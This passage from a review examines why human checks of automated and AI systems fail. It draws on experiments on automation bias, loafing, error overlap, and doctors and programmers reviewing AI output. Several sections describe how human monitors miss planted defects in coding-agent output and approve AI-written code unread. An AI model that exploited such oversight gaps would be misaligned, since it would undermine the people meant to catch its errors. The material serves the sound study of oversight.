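They are probably right about the records. A factory can log every mark the robot makes and every mark the inspector adds, but the log is unlikely to do much to motivate an inspector who knows that nobody reads it.

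The framework lists causes of reliance better than it separates them. A high opinion of an aid makes people trust it and also makes them feel dispensable, and both increase reliance. The framework treats competing tasks as a motivational cause, because people with other work to do give up more by making an effort, whereas Parasuraman and Manzey treat them as a matter of attention. An experimenter therefore can't conclude that people are loafing just because they rely more on a better aid, or on any aid when they are busy.

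### Looking for a camouflaged soldier

The framework draws on experiments in which students looked for a camouflaged soldier in about 200 pictures of the terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army base. Each picture appeared for three-quarters of a second, and about half contained a soldier. A "contrast detector" then indicated whether a soldier was present. It was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the group, and the students knew their group's figure. After seeing the detector's answer, they took as long as they liked to give their own.

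The students' error rate was .27 when the detector was wrong and .13 when it was right. Dzindolet and colleagues conclude that people misused the detector more than they disused it, however reliable it was.

This is weaker evidence of over-reliance than it looks. A student who sensibly copied a detector that is 90% accurate on every picture would err whenever the detector was wrong and never when it was right, and so would appear to over-rely on it the most. The two rates come from a statistical measure of how well students told the pictures apart, not from counts of wrong answers. But if they are roughly comparable to such counts, a student with the 90% detector would have been wrong on about 14% of the pictures and could have cut this to 10% by always copying it. A better sign of poor judgement is that students did not rely more on a reliable detector than on an unreliable one.

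In other studies, students answered and rated their confidence before they saw the detector's answer. After the last picture, they chose whether their own answers or the detector's would count on ten randomly chosen pictures, and they earned 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct one. Of those who had just learned that the detector had done far better than they had, 81% still chose their own answers. In a similar study by Moes and colleagues, 67% of students refused an aid that had made half as many errors as they had.

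The students' refusal to rely on the detector looks like algorithm aversion. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision* (Liu and Li, 2026) notes that this aversion may arise after people see an algorithm make mistakes, and that people prefer the algorithm for some objective judgements (*algorithm appreciation*). The students had seen the detector make mistakes, but the reasons they wrote down suggest that their refusal was not only about machines. In one experiment, 23% said they trusted the detector less than themselves. Others felt obliged to rely on their own work, a reason given more often by people with a human helper (44%) than by people with a machine (17%). One student thought it fairer to earn coupons for their own performance.

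Loafing alone can't explain these refusals, because a loafer should be happy to let a better partner do the job. But the students chose after they had finished searching, when relying on the detector could no longer save them any effort. The refusals therefore don't show that the students would have worked hard if the detector had let them skip the search.

Dzindolet and colleagues treat the contrast between the two sets of studies as indirect evidence for the short cut, since people over-relied on the aid only when its answer came first. The evidence is indirect because one set measured errors picture by picture, while the other measured a single decision about payment.

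### When people know how reliable each source is

Experimenters can test for belief in a machine's authority by telling people exactly how much authority it deserves. Skitka did this in three studies in which a total of 200 students made decisions about imaginary emergencies.

In one study, 70 students imagined flying a twin-engine plane, hearing a bang and smelling smoke. The computer reported a fire in engine 1, but the gauges showed that engine 2 was failing. Each student chose 18 times which engine to shut down. Each time, they learned how often the computer and the gauges were right (90%, 80% or 50%) and whether an airport was near. Following the computer scored +1 and following the gauges scored −1, so a group with no overall preference would average zero.

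The average was 0.01. When the sources differed in reliability, most students followed the better one. Two more studies, about a car and a nuclear reactor, had averages of −0.01 and 0.04.

Skitka wanted to know whether people make commission errors because they look at the gauges and discount them in favour of the computer, or because they act without looking, which Skitka calls a "short-circuited analysis". Here the students could not avoid seeing the gauge readings, and they did not favour the computer. This suggests that people in the flight simulator followed wrong instructions because they did not check the gauges, rather than because they gave the computer more authority. They could have failed to check because of a short cut, competing tasks or loafing, so the result is mainly evidence against the authority explanation.

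It doesn't rule out authority. Real inspectors don't get a card stating the robot's accuracy, and an inspector who overrates the robot may well dismiss a scratch they have seen. The averages also hide differences between people. In the aircraft study, scores clustered on either side of zero, so some students favoured the computer and others the gauges.

The car and reactor studies, in which one source advised action and the other advised carrying on as normal, found a different kind of bias. Students tended to side with whichever source advised shutting down the reactor. The average was 0.36 when the computer advised shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges did. The tendency was stronger when a mistaken decision to carry on could release radioactivity. In the car study, students preferred to stop the engine in a safe neighbourhood but had no clear preference in a dangerous one.

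In the earlier flight simulation, the aid's wrong instructions were to act, while the gauges usually indicated that no action was needed. Some of the commission errors may therefore reflect a preference for acting when in doubt, and the same advice from a person might have produced them too.

### Feeling responsible and feeling in control

If people loaf because they feel less responsible, asking them how responsible they feel might help identify loafing. The research on this seems contradictory at first.

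*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams*, by Nyilasy and colleagues, reports four experiments about bank loans, with 1,801 participants in total. In the first, people took slightly more responsibility for an imagined failure when their partner was an AI than when it was a human (d = 0.24). The other three found larger differences (d = 0.40 to 0.71). The effect appeared both when the failure involved falsified financial information and when it involved misnumbered files, and also when people judged someone else's responsibility.

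Nyilasy and colleagues think people blame the human because they see the AI as less free to choose. In the second experiment, perceived autonomy accounted statistically for about 5 points of a 12-point difference. The fourth experiment did not support the idea that people held the AI less responsible because it seemed to have less of a mind.

The experiments don't show that working with a machine protects against loafing, because none of them included people working alone. People who judged their own share still left about 41% to 52% of the responsibility with the AI.

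The experiments also measured blame after a failure, not how careful people were beforehand. *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, uses the philosopher Hans Jonas's distinction between answering for harm already done and having a *sense of responsibility*, which involves thinking ahead about what one's actions might cause.

Liu and Li found what looks like the opposite pattern. They had 300 people read about a legal decision that turned out badly and rate the human reviewer's responsibility from 1 to 7. The average rating was 5.56 when the AI had only searched and organised documents, 4.44 when it had made a recommendation that the human could revise, and 3.87 when it had done most of the analysis and the human mainly checked for obvious procedural errors.

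The two findings are compatible. Nyilasy and colleagues changed the partner but kept the job the same, while Liu and Li gave the human a smaller job and fewer chances to intervene as the AI's role grew. It is reasonable to blame someone less for a decision they could hardly influence. For the inspection line, this suggests the design of the inspector's job may affect responsibility more than whether the partner is a machine.

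Researchers have also studied the *sense of agency*, the feeling of controlling one's own actions and, through them, events in the world. In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) had 13 people supervise a simulated aircraft that had to avoid other traffic. At the lowest of four levels of automation, they chose a new heading, set it and pressed a button to carry it out. At the highest, they only watched. The more the system did, the less people felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

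Berberian and colleagues also measured the sense of agency less directly, through *intentional binding*, the tendency to perceive the time between a movement and its effect as shorter when the movement is deliberate than when it is involuntary. In the simulator, estimates of this time grew longer as automation increased, which fits a weaker sense of agency. But this measure may not work well with machines. *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* reports that binding tracked the sense of agency when two people acted together, but not when a person acted with a computer.

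The people in the simulator were right to feel less in control, because they were doing less. Feeling that way is not loafing, any more than it is for a passenger on a train.

A lower sense of agency may not go together with lower effort. *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking* (Chen and Zhang, 2025) found that people felt less agency when a system was more automated, but more when it was more reliable. Loafing should increase with reliability, because a more reliable partner makes a person feel more dispensable. In the driver studies that MIT Sloan Management Review describes, people who trusted a self-driving car more were less likely to stay alert enough to take over. Their sense of agency did not significantly influence whether they intended to take over if something went wrong. These drivers generally said they accepted responsibility for the car, so a driver who accepts responsibility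 may still not be watching the road.

A machine partner also does not seem to weaken people's sense of agency much more than a human partner does. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses* found no significant difference between the two in sense of agency or task performance. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026) found that people who told a computer to act lacked the immediate feeling of having acted themselves, much like people who instruct another person. That feeling is different from a considered judgement about responsibility, and it may fade during the work even if the person accepts the blame when asked afterwards.

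### An experiment that would isolate loafing

An experiment on loafing should measure effort directly and keep everything else about the machine the same. Participants would all inspect the same boards after the same robot, with the same marks and missed defects. They would have no second task and would all see the same record of the robot's accuracy.

The experimenters would tell half of the participants that a supervisor will see which defects they personally found, and the other half that the supervisor will see only a joint total for them and the robot. Within each half, some would learn that theirs is the last check, and the rest that another machine will test every board afterwards.

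Taking a short cut, having competing tasks or believing in the robot's authority should affect all four groups about equally. If people are loafing, effort should be lowest among those whose work is counted only as part of a joint total and who expect another test to follow.

But searching less because of a later test could be sensible, so the comparison between personal and joint results is more informative. A scratched board costs the factory the same whether or not the supervisor knows who found the scratch. If people search less carefully only because nobody can tell their work from the robot's, they aren't just saving effort for where it is more useful.

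Even people who work alone may also work harder when a supervisor is watching. The experiment therefore needs two more groups who inspect the boards without a robot, one with their names on the results and one anonymously. If people loaf with the robot, putting their names on the results should raise effort more among those who work with it than among those who work alone.

To measure that effort, the experimenters could stop the task now and then, cover the screen and ask what was on the part of the board the participant had just examined. Mouse movements alone would not be enough, because people can look at something without taking it in.

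## Brittle systems and the arithmetic of a human check

An inspector who checks parts after a robot and misses a scratch may be loafing, or may trust the robot too much. For the customer, the reason matters less than how many defects get through. That number depends on both how the machine fails and how closely the person looks.

### Why learned systems fail abruptly

Engineers collect pictures of boards, label the defects and run a program that adjusts a large set of internal numbers until its answers match the labels. Nobody writes a rule for what a scratch looks like, so the program uses whatever separated good boards from bad ones in those pictures, including accidental differences. If the photographer used a brighter lamp for most of the scratched boards, for example, the program may treat glare as a sign of a scratch.

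Engineers usually test the system on pictures they held back from the same collection. A score of 95% is good evidence about boards like those, but much weaker evidence about next year's, which may come from another supplier and have a glossier coating. Unless engineers add a way to flag unfamiliar boards, the system sorts each new board into one of its usual categories, sometimes with a high confidence score.

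*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) lists similar failures in language models for clinical use. In a 2024 study, the models' accuracy changed when researchers reordered the clinical information, which a doctor would hardly regard as a different case. Newer models may be steadier, but a 2025 study found that models gave inconsistent answers when run repeatedly on identical inputs, and another found that they accepted unsafe premises instead of correcting them. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) describes how models given a narrow task leave out safety-critical findings that they would otherwise report.

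A wrong answer also tends to look like a right one. A jammed robot arm stops the line, but a vision system that misses a scratch passes the board on without marking it, as it does when there is no scratch.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well people catch errors of this kind. Thirty-six people completed short programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a planted defect but still passed the checks that participants had to run. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions. People fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks. When they failed to fix it, 79% of the confidence ratings for their work were 4 or 5 out of 5.

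### What people can add, and what they are bad at

A human check can help because people often have information the machine never received. An inspector may have heard about a new supplier, and can wipe a board to see whether an apparent crack is only dust. A driver whose car computer recommends pulling over knows what the neighbourhood is like.

People and models also make different mistakes. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, asked both 3,957 questions on subjects including deceptive models and unsafe plans by AI agents. The most common answer among three people was right 62.5% of the time, and the model Sonnet's answer 65.3%. On 12.7% of the questions, the people's answer was right and the model's was wrong, so someone who always knew which to choose would have scored 78.0%.

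The researchers picked tasks on which models did fairly badly, so people would probably add less where a machine does well. Choosing between the two answers was also hard, and the automatic methods they tried did slightly worse on average than always using the better source.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) objected that automation leaves people the work they are worst at. Designers of industrial plants automated what they could and left operators an arbitrary collection of tasks, including watching for rare failures. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

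Operators who rarely control a process by hand also lose the skill, which they need most when something goes wrong. Bainbridge thought that automated plants might be relying on skills that operators had learned under manual control and that the next generation would not have. If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than people, the operator has no good basis for judging those decisions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer", applying the argument about lost skills to today's AI agents.

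Only part of this objection applies to the inspection line. The inspector can look at the board without following the robot's calculations, and taking another minute to do so won't cause an accident. But the problem of rare events does apply, since students in the circuit-board experiment searched for about an hour before the robot missed anything.

### Worse than what?

The claim that a human check compounds brittleness could mean that the person and machine together do worse than any of the following:

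- **The machine alone.** The factory would do better to remove the inspector.
- **The person alone.** The factory would do better to remove the robot.
- **Two independent checks.** Both may be worth keeping, but they give less protection than their separate records suggest.

Two checks are independent if a miss by one does not make a miss by the other more likely. If the robot misses 5% of defects, the inspector misses 20%, and their checks are independent, 1% of defects would get past both (0.05 × 0.20).

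Researchers often compare a human-AI pair with whichever partner does better alone. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which combinations of people and AI did significantly worse than the better of the two. The combinations lost performance when the AI was better than the people and gained when it was not. A pair can do worse than the better partner and still outperform the weaker one, so the result does not mean that people usually do better without AI.

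### Two worked examples

In the circuit-board experiment, the robot missed 5 of 96 defects, or 5.2%. Students working alone missed 15.4% of those five, and students working with the robot missed 34%. If students never delete the robot's correct marks, the pair can miss only defects that the robot missed, so it misses 34% of 5.2%, or about 1.8% of all defects. If the student were as attentive as those working alone, the pair would miss about 0.8%.

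In the flight simulation, students with the aid handled 94.4% of events correctly when it gave a correct prompt, and students without it handled 81.7% of the same events correctly, a gain of 12.7 percentage points. On the 12 events where the aid failed, students with it handled an average of 5.64 correctly (47.0%) and students without it handled 11.83 (98.6%), a loss of 51.6 points.

The table compares the error rates. "Full attention" means that people with the machine handle its failures as well as people without it do.

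| | Inspection: defects missed | Flight: events handled wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 5.2% | 12% |
| Person alone | 15.4% | 16.3% |
| Pair, as measured | 1.8% | 11.3% |
| Pair, with full attention | 0.8% | 5.1% |

On the inspection task, the pair does much better than either partner alone, but it misses more than twice as many defects as independent checks would. On the flight task, the pair does better than a person alone but hardly better than the aid alone. A device that carried out every prompt would have handled 88 of the 100 events correctly, and the aided students averaged 88.67.

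These results depend on how often the machine fails. If people kept overlooking 34% of the defects the robot missed, the pair would do worse than a person alone once the robot missed more than about 45% of defects (0.154 ÷ 0.34). This assumes that a person alone misses 15.4% of defects. Over the whole experiment, students working alone missed about 20%, which would raise the break-even point to about 58%.

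The flight aid breaks even at a much lower failure rate, about 20% of events, because each failure does about four times as much harm as a correct prompt does good.

That 20% is rough because the unaided students were given no wrong instructions to follow, so the study's design partly accounts for their nearly perfect score on the 12 failures. If we count only the events on which the aid stayed silent as failures, the break-even point is about 25%.

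The scoring adds more uncertainty. Unaided students had no prompts for any of the events, yet they noticed 97% of the silent ones and handled only 82% of the 88 others. This may be because even a wrong button press counted as noticing a silent event.

### If the machine fails more often

All the break-even points assume that people's behaviour stays the same as failures become more common, which is unlikely. An inspector would soon notice that a robot was missing 45% of defects, and would probably start searching harder. Cymek notes that a poor partner can make people put in more effort. The real break-even points may therefore be higher, at least when people can see the failures.

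The extra care may not last long. In the programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure. When one correct task came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. Those 11 came from six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

People also cannot respond to failures they do not notice. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a fault by compensating for it until the problem is out of control, and argued that automatic systems should fail obviously. A brittle inspection system instead fails silently when it passes a new kind of damage.

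Suppose the robot misses every case of that damage. Until the inspector adjusts, the pair misses 34% of these cases, while a person working alone might miss about 15%. Over a whole year, the pair could still do better than either partner alone, because most boards are familiar. But in the week when the new boards arrive, an inspector who had never worked with the robot would miss less of the damage. The inspector who had made less effort because of the robot would still catch about two-thirds of it, while the robot alone would catch none.

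### Failing on the same cases

A person who tries hard may still miss what the machine misses, because some cases are difficult for both. In *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2002) therefore treat a person and a computer that read X-ray films for cancer as one system, whose dependability rests partly on how differently the two fail.

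Amoei and colleagues give an invented example with 1,000 medical cases. Only the doctor is wrong on 8.0% of cases, only the model on 6.0%, and both on 1.5%. In total, the doctor is wrong on 9.5% and the model on 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.71% of cases, so the overlap in the example is 2.1 times as large.

Systems with different designs can still fail on the same cases. Amoei and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment in which 27 independently written versions of a program each ran a million tests. The versions failed on the same tests much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. In mammography, lesions that are hard for radiologists to diagnose are also hard for AI. Language models may also learn doctors' misleading habits of thought from medical texts.

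The same pattern appears in the data from Shi and colleagues. The people and Sonnet were both wrong on the same 22% of the questions, whereas their separate error rates would give 13% if their errors were independent. But people are probably a better check on a model than another model is. The correlation between errors was 0.41 for people and models, and 0.60 for two models. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a study of synthetic legal evidence, found a wider gap, with correlations of 0.26 to 0.34 between people and models and 0.66 to 0.84 among models.

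This makes the inspection result look better than it might be in a real factory. The experimenters staged the robot's work, so the defects it "missed" were not necessarily hard to see, and students working alone found a slightly higher share of them than of all defects. A real robot may miss mostly faint scratches. If a fully attentive person missed 40% of those, the pair would let through about 2.1% of all defects.

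Errors can also overlap because one partner influences the other. In two comparisons by Shi and colleagues, on questions the model got wrong, people were right 36% to 37% of the time without help and 21% to 22% of the time with help from a model, although their overall accuracy hardly changed. These comparisons do not prove that the help caused the drop. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a milder result, in which AI suggestions helped when the AI was right and made no meaningful difference when it was wrong.

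Doctors can also influence the model. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases in which a model listed all the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered after the doctor, but only 3% of the time when it answered first.

### Better machines give people fewer reasons to look

Making a machine more reliable does not necessarily reduce the number of errors that get through. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models how long a sensible person would check an AI's draft. In one example, a mistake takes five minutes on average to find, ten minutes to fix, and 600 minutes to deal with if it gets through. The table applies the model to four machines.

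| Drafts with a mistake | Time spent checking | Drafts with a mistake after checking |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | 0.5% |

The person checks until the remaining risk is too small to justify another minute of checking. That level of risk is the same however good the draft was, so a better machine saves time but does not improve the final work until its drafts are good enough not to need checking.

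This behaviour is reasonable if the machine's error rate is stable, but risky if the machine is brittle. A person who has learned that 2% of drafts contain a mistake checks for 4.3 minutes and catches about 58% of the mistakes. If the rate suddenly rises to 20% and the person still checks for 4.3 minutes, mistakes get through in 8.5% of drafts, ten times as many as before. Lijo tested some of the model's predictions on AI reviewers but not on people, who may check more or less than the model implies.

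In the more pessimistic model in Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, people's effort can fall so far that a better algorithm produces worse combined results. Even if people try just as hard, they may catch fewer errors, because human inspectors are disproportionately likely to miss rare targets, as *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out. The same paper points out that volume also matters. If a review agency makes half as many mistakes per application but AI triples the number of applications it receives, it will approve 50% more harmful ones.

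Paying inspectors for accuracy becomes more expensive as the machine improves. Suppose a careful check always catches the robot's mistakes but takes effort that an inspector values at 10p. The factory pays a bonus for each correct board, so an inspector who skips the check loses the bonus only when the robot is wrong. If that happens on 10% of boards, a bonus of £1 is just enough to make checking worthwhile. At 1% the bonus has to be £10, and at 0.1% it has to be £100, which the factory would owe on nearly every board.

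Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, proved that no payment rule based only on accuracy escapes this problem. The required payment may grow more slowly under some rules, but it still has no upper limit. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon described a version of the paradox earlier. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, they found that a company might rationally prefer a less reliable system because it keeps people more engaged.

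### A reviewer in name only

A human reviewer can also reassure people without protecting them. Wilson and colleagues call this "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. They argue that the phrase "human in the loop" implies safety but reveals little about what the person can see, when they can intervene or whether intervening makes any difference. They also cite Ben Green, who argues that policies requiring human oversight allow government agencies to adopt flawed algorithms and avoid responsibility for the resulting harm.

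The label can also have legal effects. Wilson and colleagues point out that some rights under the EU's data protection law apply only to decisions made solely by automated processing. A person who is refused a loan may therefore have fewer rights because an employee clicked to approve the computer's refusal.

Their criticism is of claims made without evidence and does not show that human checks are useless. In the circuit-board experiment, the person cut the share of missed defects from 5.2% to 1.8%, though a real benefit like this can still lead to a bad decision.

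Suppose a factory has a second automated test, which catches 80% of the defects the robot misses, so about 1.0% get through. If the manager drops that test because an inspector now reviews every board, the share rises to about 1.8%.

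## Evidence from medicine, software and military use

The circuit-board and flight figures come from students who had used the machine for an hour or two. Doctors, programmers and soldiers check machines as part of their work or training, so their mistakes are closer to the ones a human in the loop is meant to prevent.

Studies of medicine, software and military use can show how well a human check works, but they seldom show why it fails. Almost none isolate the effect of favouritism or loafing, because most researchers varied the machine's advice rather than the group it belonged to or the person's share of the responsibility.

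Some studies compared the human-machine pair with the person alone, a few with the machine alone, and several with neither.

### Averages over many experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64, where g is a version of d that corrects for small samples), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% interval from −0.39 to −0.07).

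The second standard is demanding, because a hospital or factory often doesn't know in advance whether its staff or its software will do better. It is also slightly biased against the combination, since the higher of two measured scores may be higher partly by luck.

People and AI working together outperformed either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Combinations also did worse than the better of the two alone on tasks with a fixed set of answers (g = −0.27), which would include passing or rejecting a circuit board. On tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, the average effect was positive (g = 0.19) but not clearly different from zero.

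Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the pattern with experiments in which the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. With the AI's help, people's accuracy rose from 55% to 69% at spotting fake hotel reviews and from 81% to 90% at identifying birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves.

Loafing can't explain the hotel result, although the result looks like support for the strong claim that a human check makes a machine more dangerous. The AI scored 73% alone, and someone who made no effort and accepted its every answer would have scored the same. To score 69%, people must have overruled the AI and been wrong more often than right when they did. In more than 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the same reasoning applies to most cases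 in which a person working with a better AI did worse than the AI alone. If people were loafing, the pair would do about as well as the AI in cases where a careful person could have improved on it.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the earlier meta-analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers, read them and extract the numbers. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people and AI together again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18). Few of the papers were in the earlier meta-analysis, so the pattern is probably not limited to older systems. The two meta-analyses' intervals for the loss overlap a good deal, so there is no clear sign that the losses have grown.

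Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a score for the AI alone, so most experiments in this field can't show whether the person improved on the AI. The human researchers also audited just 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work.

Both meta-analyses measure overall performance, so they don't separate out the cases the AI got wrong. A person might make a few ordinary answers worse and still catch a rare and serious failure. Experimenters studying how people handle failures have to know when the machine is wrong, and the easiest way is to plant the errors.

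### Doctors who receive wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the system some credibility. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

The table shows the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly. The last column is the average of the two rates, weighted by the experiment's 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions.

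| Radiologists | AI right | AI wrong | All 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |
| Anyone who always copied the AI | 100% | 0% | 70% |

Experience helped a lot when the AI was wrong, though even very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of those mammograms correctly. It made almost no difference when the AI was right. The less experienced groups did worse than if they had copied the AI every time, because they rejected about a fifth of its correct suggestions and accepted most of the wrong ones. On this calculation, only the very experienced group did better than the AI alone, and the difference was small.

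However, the experimenters chose the 30% error rate, and a real hospital would be unlikely to keep a system that failed so often. The study compared radiologists given wrong advice with the same radiologists given correct advice. No group worked unaided, so it is hard to say how many of the 12 mammograms the radiologists would have misjudged without advice.

A randomised trial in Pakistan tested whether training protects doctors from automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports on 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the experimenters had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

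Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given advice with planted errors in some cases scored 73.3%. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. The second group's averages include three cases with error-free advice. If the second group did as well on those three as the first group did, it chose the right diagnosis in about 62% of the cases with planted errors.

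The doctors often got the right answer when ChatGPT's advice was wrong, but some of them may never have seen that advice. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT at all. The trial also had no unaided group, so it shows that wrong advice led to worse results than right advice, but not whether these doctors would have done better with no advice.

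An unaided comparison group matters because doctors can make the same wrong diagnosis as an AI without seeing its suggestion. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) tested an AI that suggested diagnoses while doctors were still questioning the patient. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the doctors' own first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (56.9%) if they could see it and in 19 of 47 (40.4%) if it was hidden.

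The difference was not statistically significant. Even if it is real, seeing the suggestion explains only about 16 of the 57 percentage points. The rest is overlap between the errors that humans and machines make independently. Someone who saw only the first group might have concluded that more than half of the doctors were deferring to the machine.

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, found 13 studies that separated correct advice from incorrect advice. Incorrect advice often lowered performance, but people agreed with it less often than with correct advice. Experts and more self-confident people were harder to mislead. Doctors therefore check the advice, but not well enough to cancel the effect of its errors.

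How much harm this does overall depends on how often the AI is right. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), clinicians made an initial diagnosis from ear images, saw the AI's answer and then gave a final diagnosis. Across 1,300 assessments, they corrected 384 of their initial errors and changed 46 initially correct diagnoses to wrong ones.

Bad advice can explain at most 13 of those 46. In the other 33, the clinician and the AI agreed on the right diagnosis, but the clinician then changed it. When the clinician and the AI disagreed at first, the clinician adopted a wrong answer from the AI 16 times and reached the right diagnosis by rejecting the AI's answer 33 times. These clinicians were reasonably good at resisting the AI's errors, but they had to commit to an answer first, and the AI was right in most of the disagreements.

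Only one of these medical trials measured the doctor alone, the AI alone and the pair. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) gave 70 American doctors written cases and a version of GPT-4 instructed to act as a collaborator. The doctor and the AI each analysed the case, and the AI then listed where they agreed and disagreed. Some doctors saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, and others saw it afterwards.

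| Who diagnosed | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctor with conventional resources | 75% |
| Doctor first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then doctor | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The abstract gives 90% for the AI alone, which seems to be the median rather than the average. With either figure, the pairs did better than doctors without AI and did not differ significantly from the AI alone. The unaided scores came from the doctors who saw the AI's analysis afterwards, so part of their improvement might come from a second look at the case. Their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after they saw the AI's analysis.

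The paper's title has the word "teammate" in it, and some doctors did treat the system socially. Doctors who gave their own analysis first thanked the AI or praised its ideas more often than doctors who saw the AI's analysis first, but they scored 8.9 percentage points lower on the final diagnosis and next steps. So the friendlier group, if anything, gained less from the AI. Politeness to a chatbot is also weak evidence that a doctor believes they share a result with it. And because Everett and colleagues did not plant any errors, the trial can't show whether the friendlier doctors would have been slower to notice one.

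### Programmers who approve more changes

How well people check automated systems is harder to measure in software than in medicine. Experimenters in medicine usually know the right diagnosis, but a software company may not learn for months that a change to its code was faulty.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of changes each engineer merged into the code. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 changes a month, up from 21.2, and the company labelled about 90% of changes as written by AI. The share of changes that developers later undid did not rise.

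On that measure, the human check seems to have coped with twice as much work. But the reviewing itself had changed.

| Share of changes with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The company was handling 3.1 times as many changes with only 1.5 times as many reviewers. If the shares of changes with no human review (11% before, 32% after) are comparable over the same period, the number of such changes rose about ninefold (3.1 × 32% ÷ 11%).

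As AI came to write the code and also check it, the typical reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Loafing reviewers would probably have commented on fewer changes. This looks more like people with a fixed amount of attention and a growing workload, which is closer to complacency under competing tasks.

When He and colleagues compared code changes by the same author in the same month, and allowed for size, those labelled as written by AI received about 9% more human comments than the others. They were also about as likely to receive a human review. These results don't fit favouritism towards the machine, although the AI-written changes may have been more complicated in ways that size doesn't capture.

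Some loafing is still possible. A reviewer who can see that an AI has already approved a change may find it easier to approve the change without reading it closely. He and colleagues did not compare reviewers who could see the automated review with those who couldn't. An approval without comments also doesn't show whether the reviewer read the change carefully or not at all.

The flat revert rate is weak evidence of how well people review code, because developers revert a change only if they notice a problem, trace it to that change and decide to undo it. The rate doesn't include security holes that nobody has found yet, or code that works today but will be hard to maintain. Worse checking could even lower the rate, because people who read less of the code may notice fewer reasons to revert it.

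Developers can also repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all changes. He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old defects or new ones. They found no real difference in how likely developers were to submit a bug fix or a new feature in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change. They interpret these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but accept that they can't rule out slower damage.

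The baseline was the same company before the change. Nobody ran the company's AI-written code without human review, or counted the faults reviewers caught. Reverts could have stayed flat because reviewers remained as effective as before, or because their comments had never prevented many reverts.

### Cadets and their advisers

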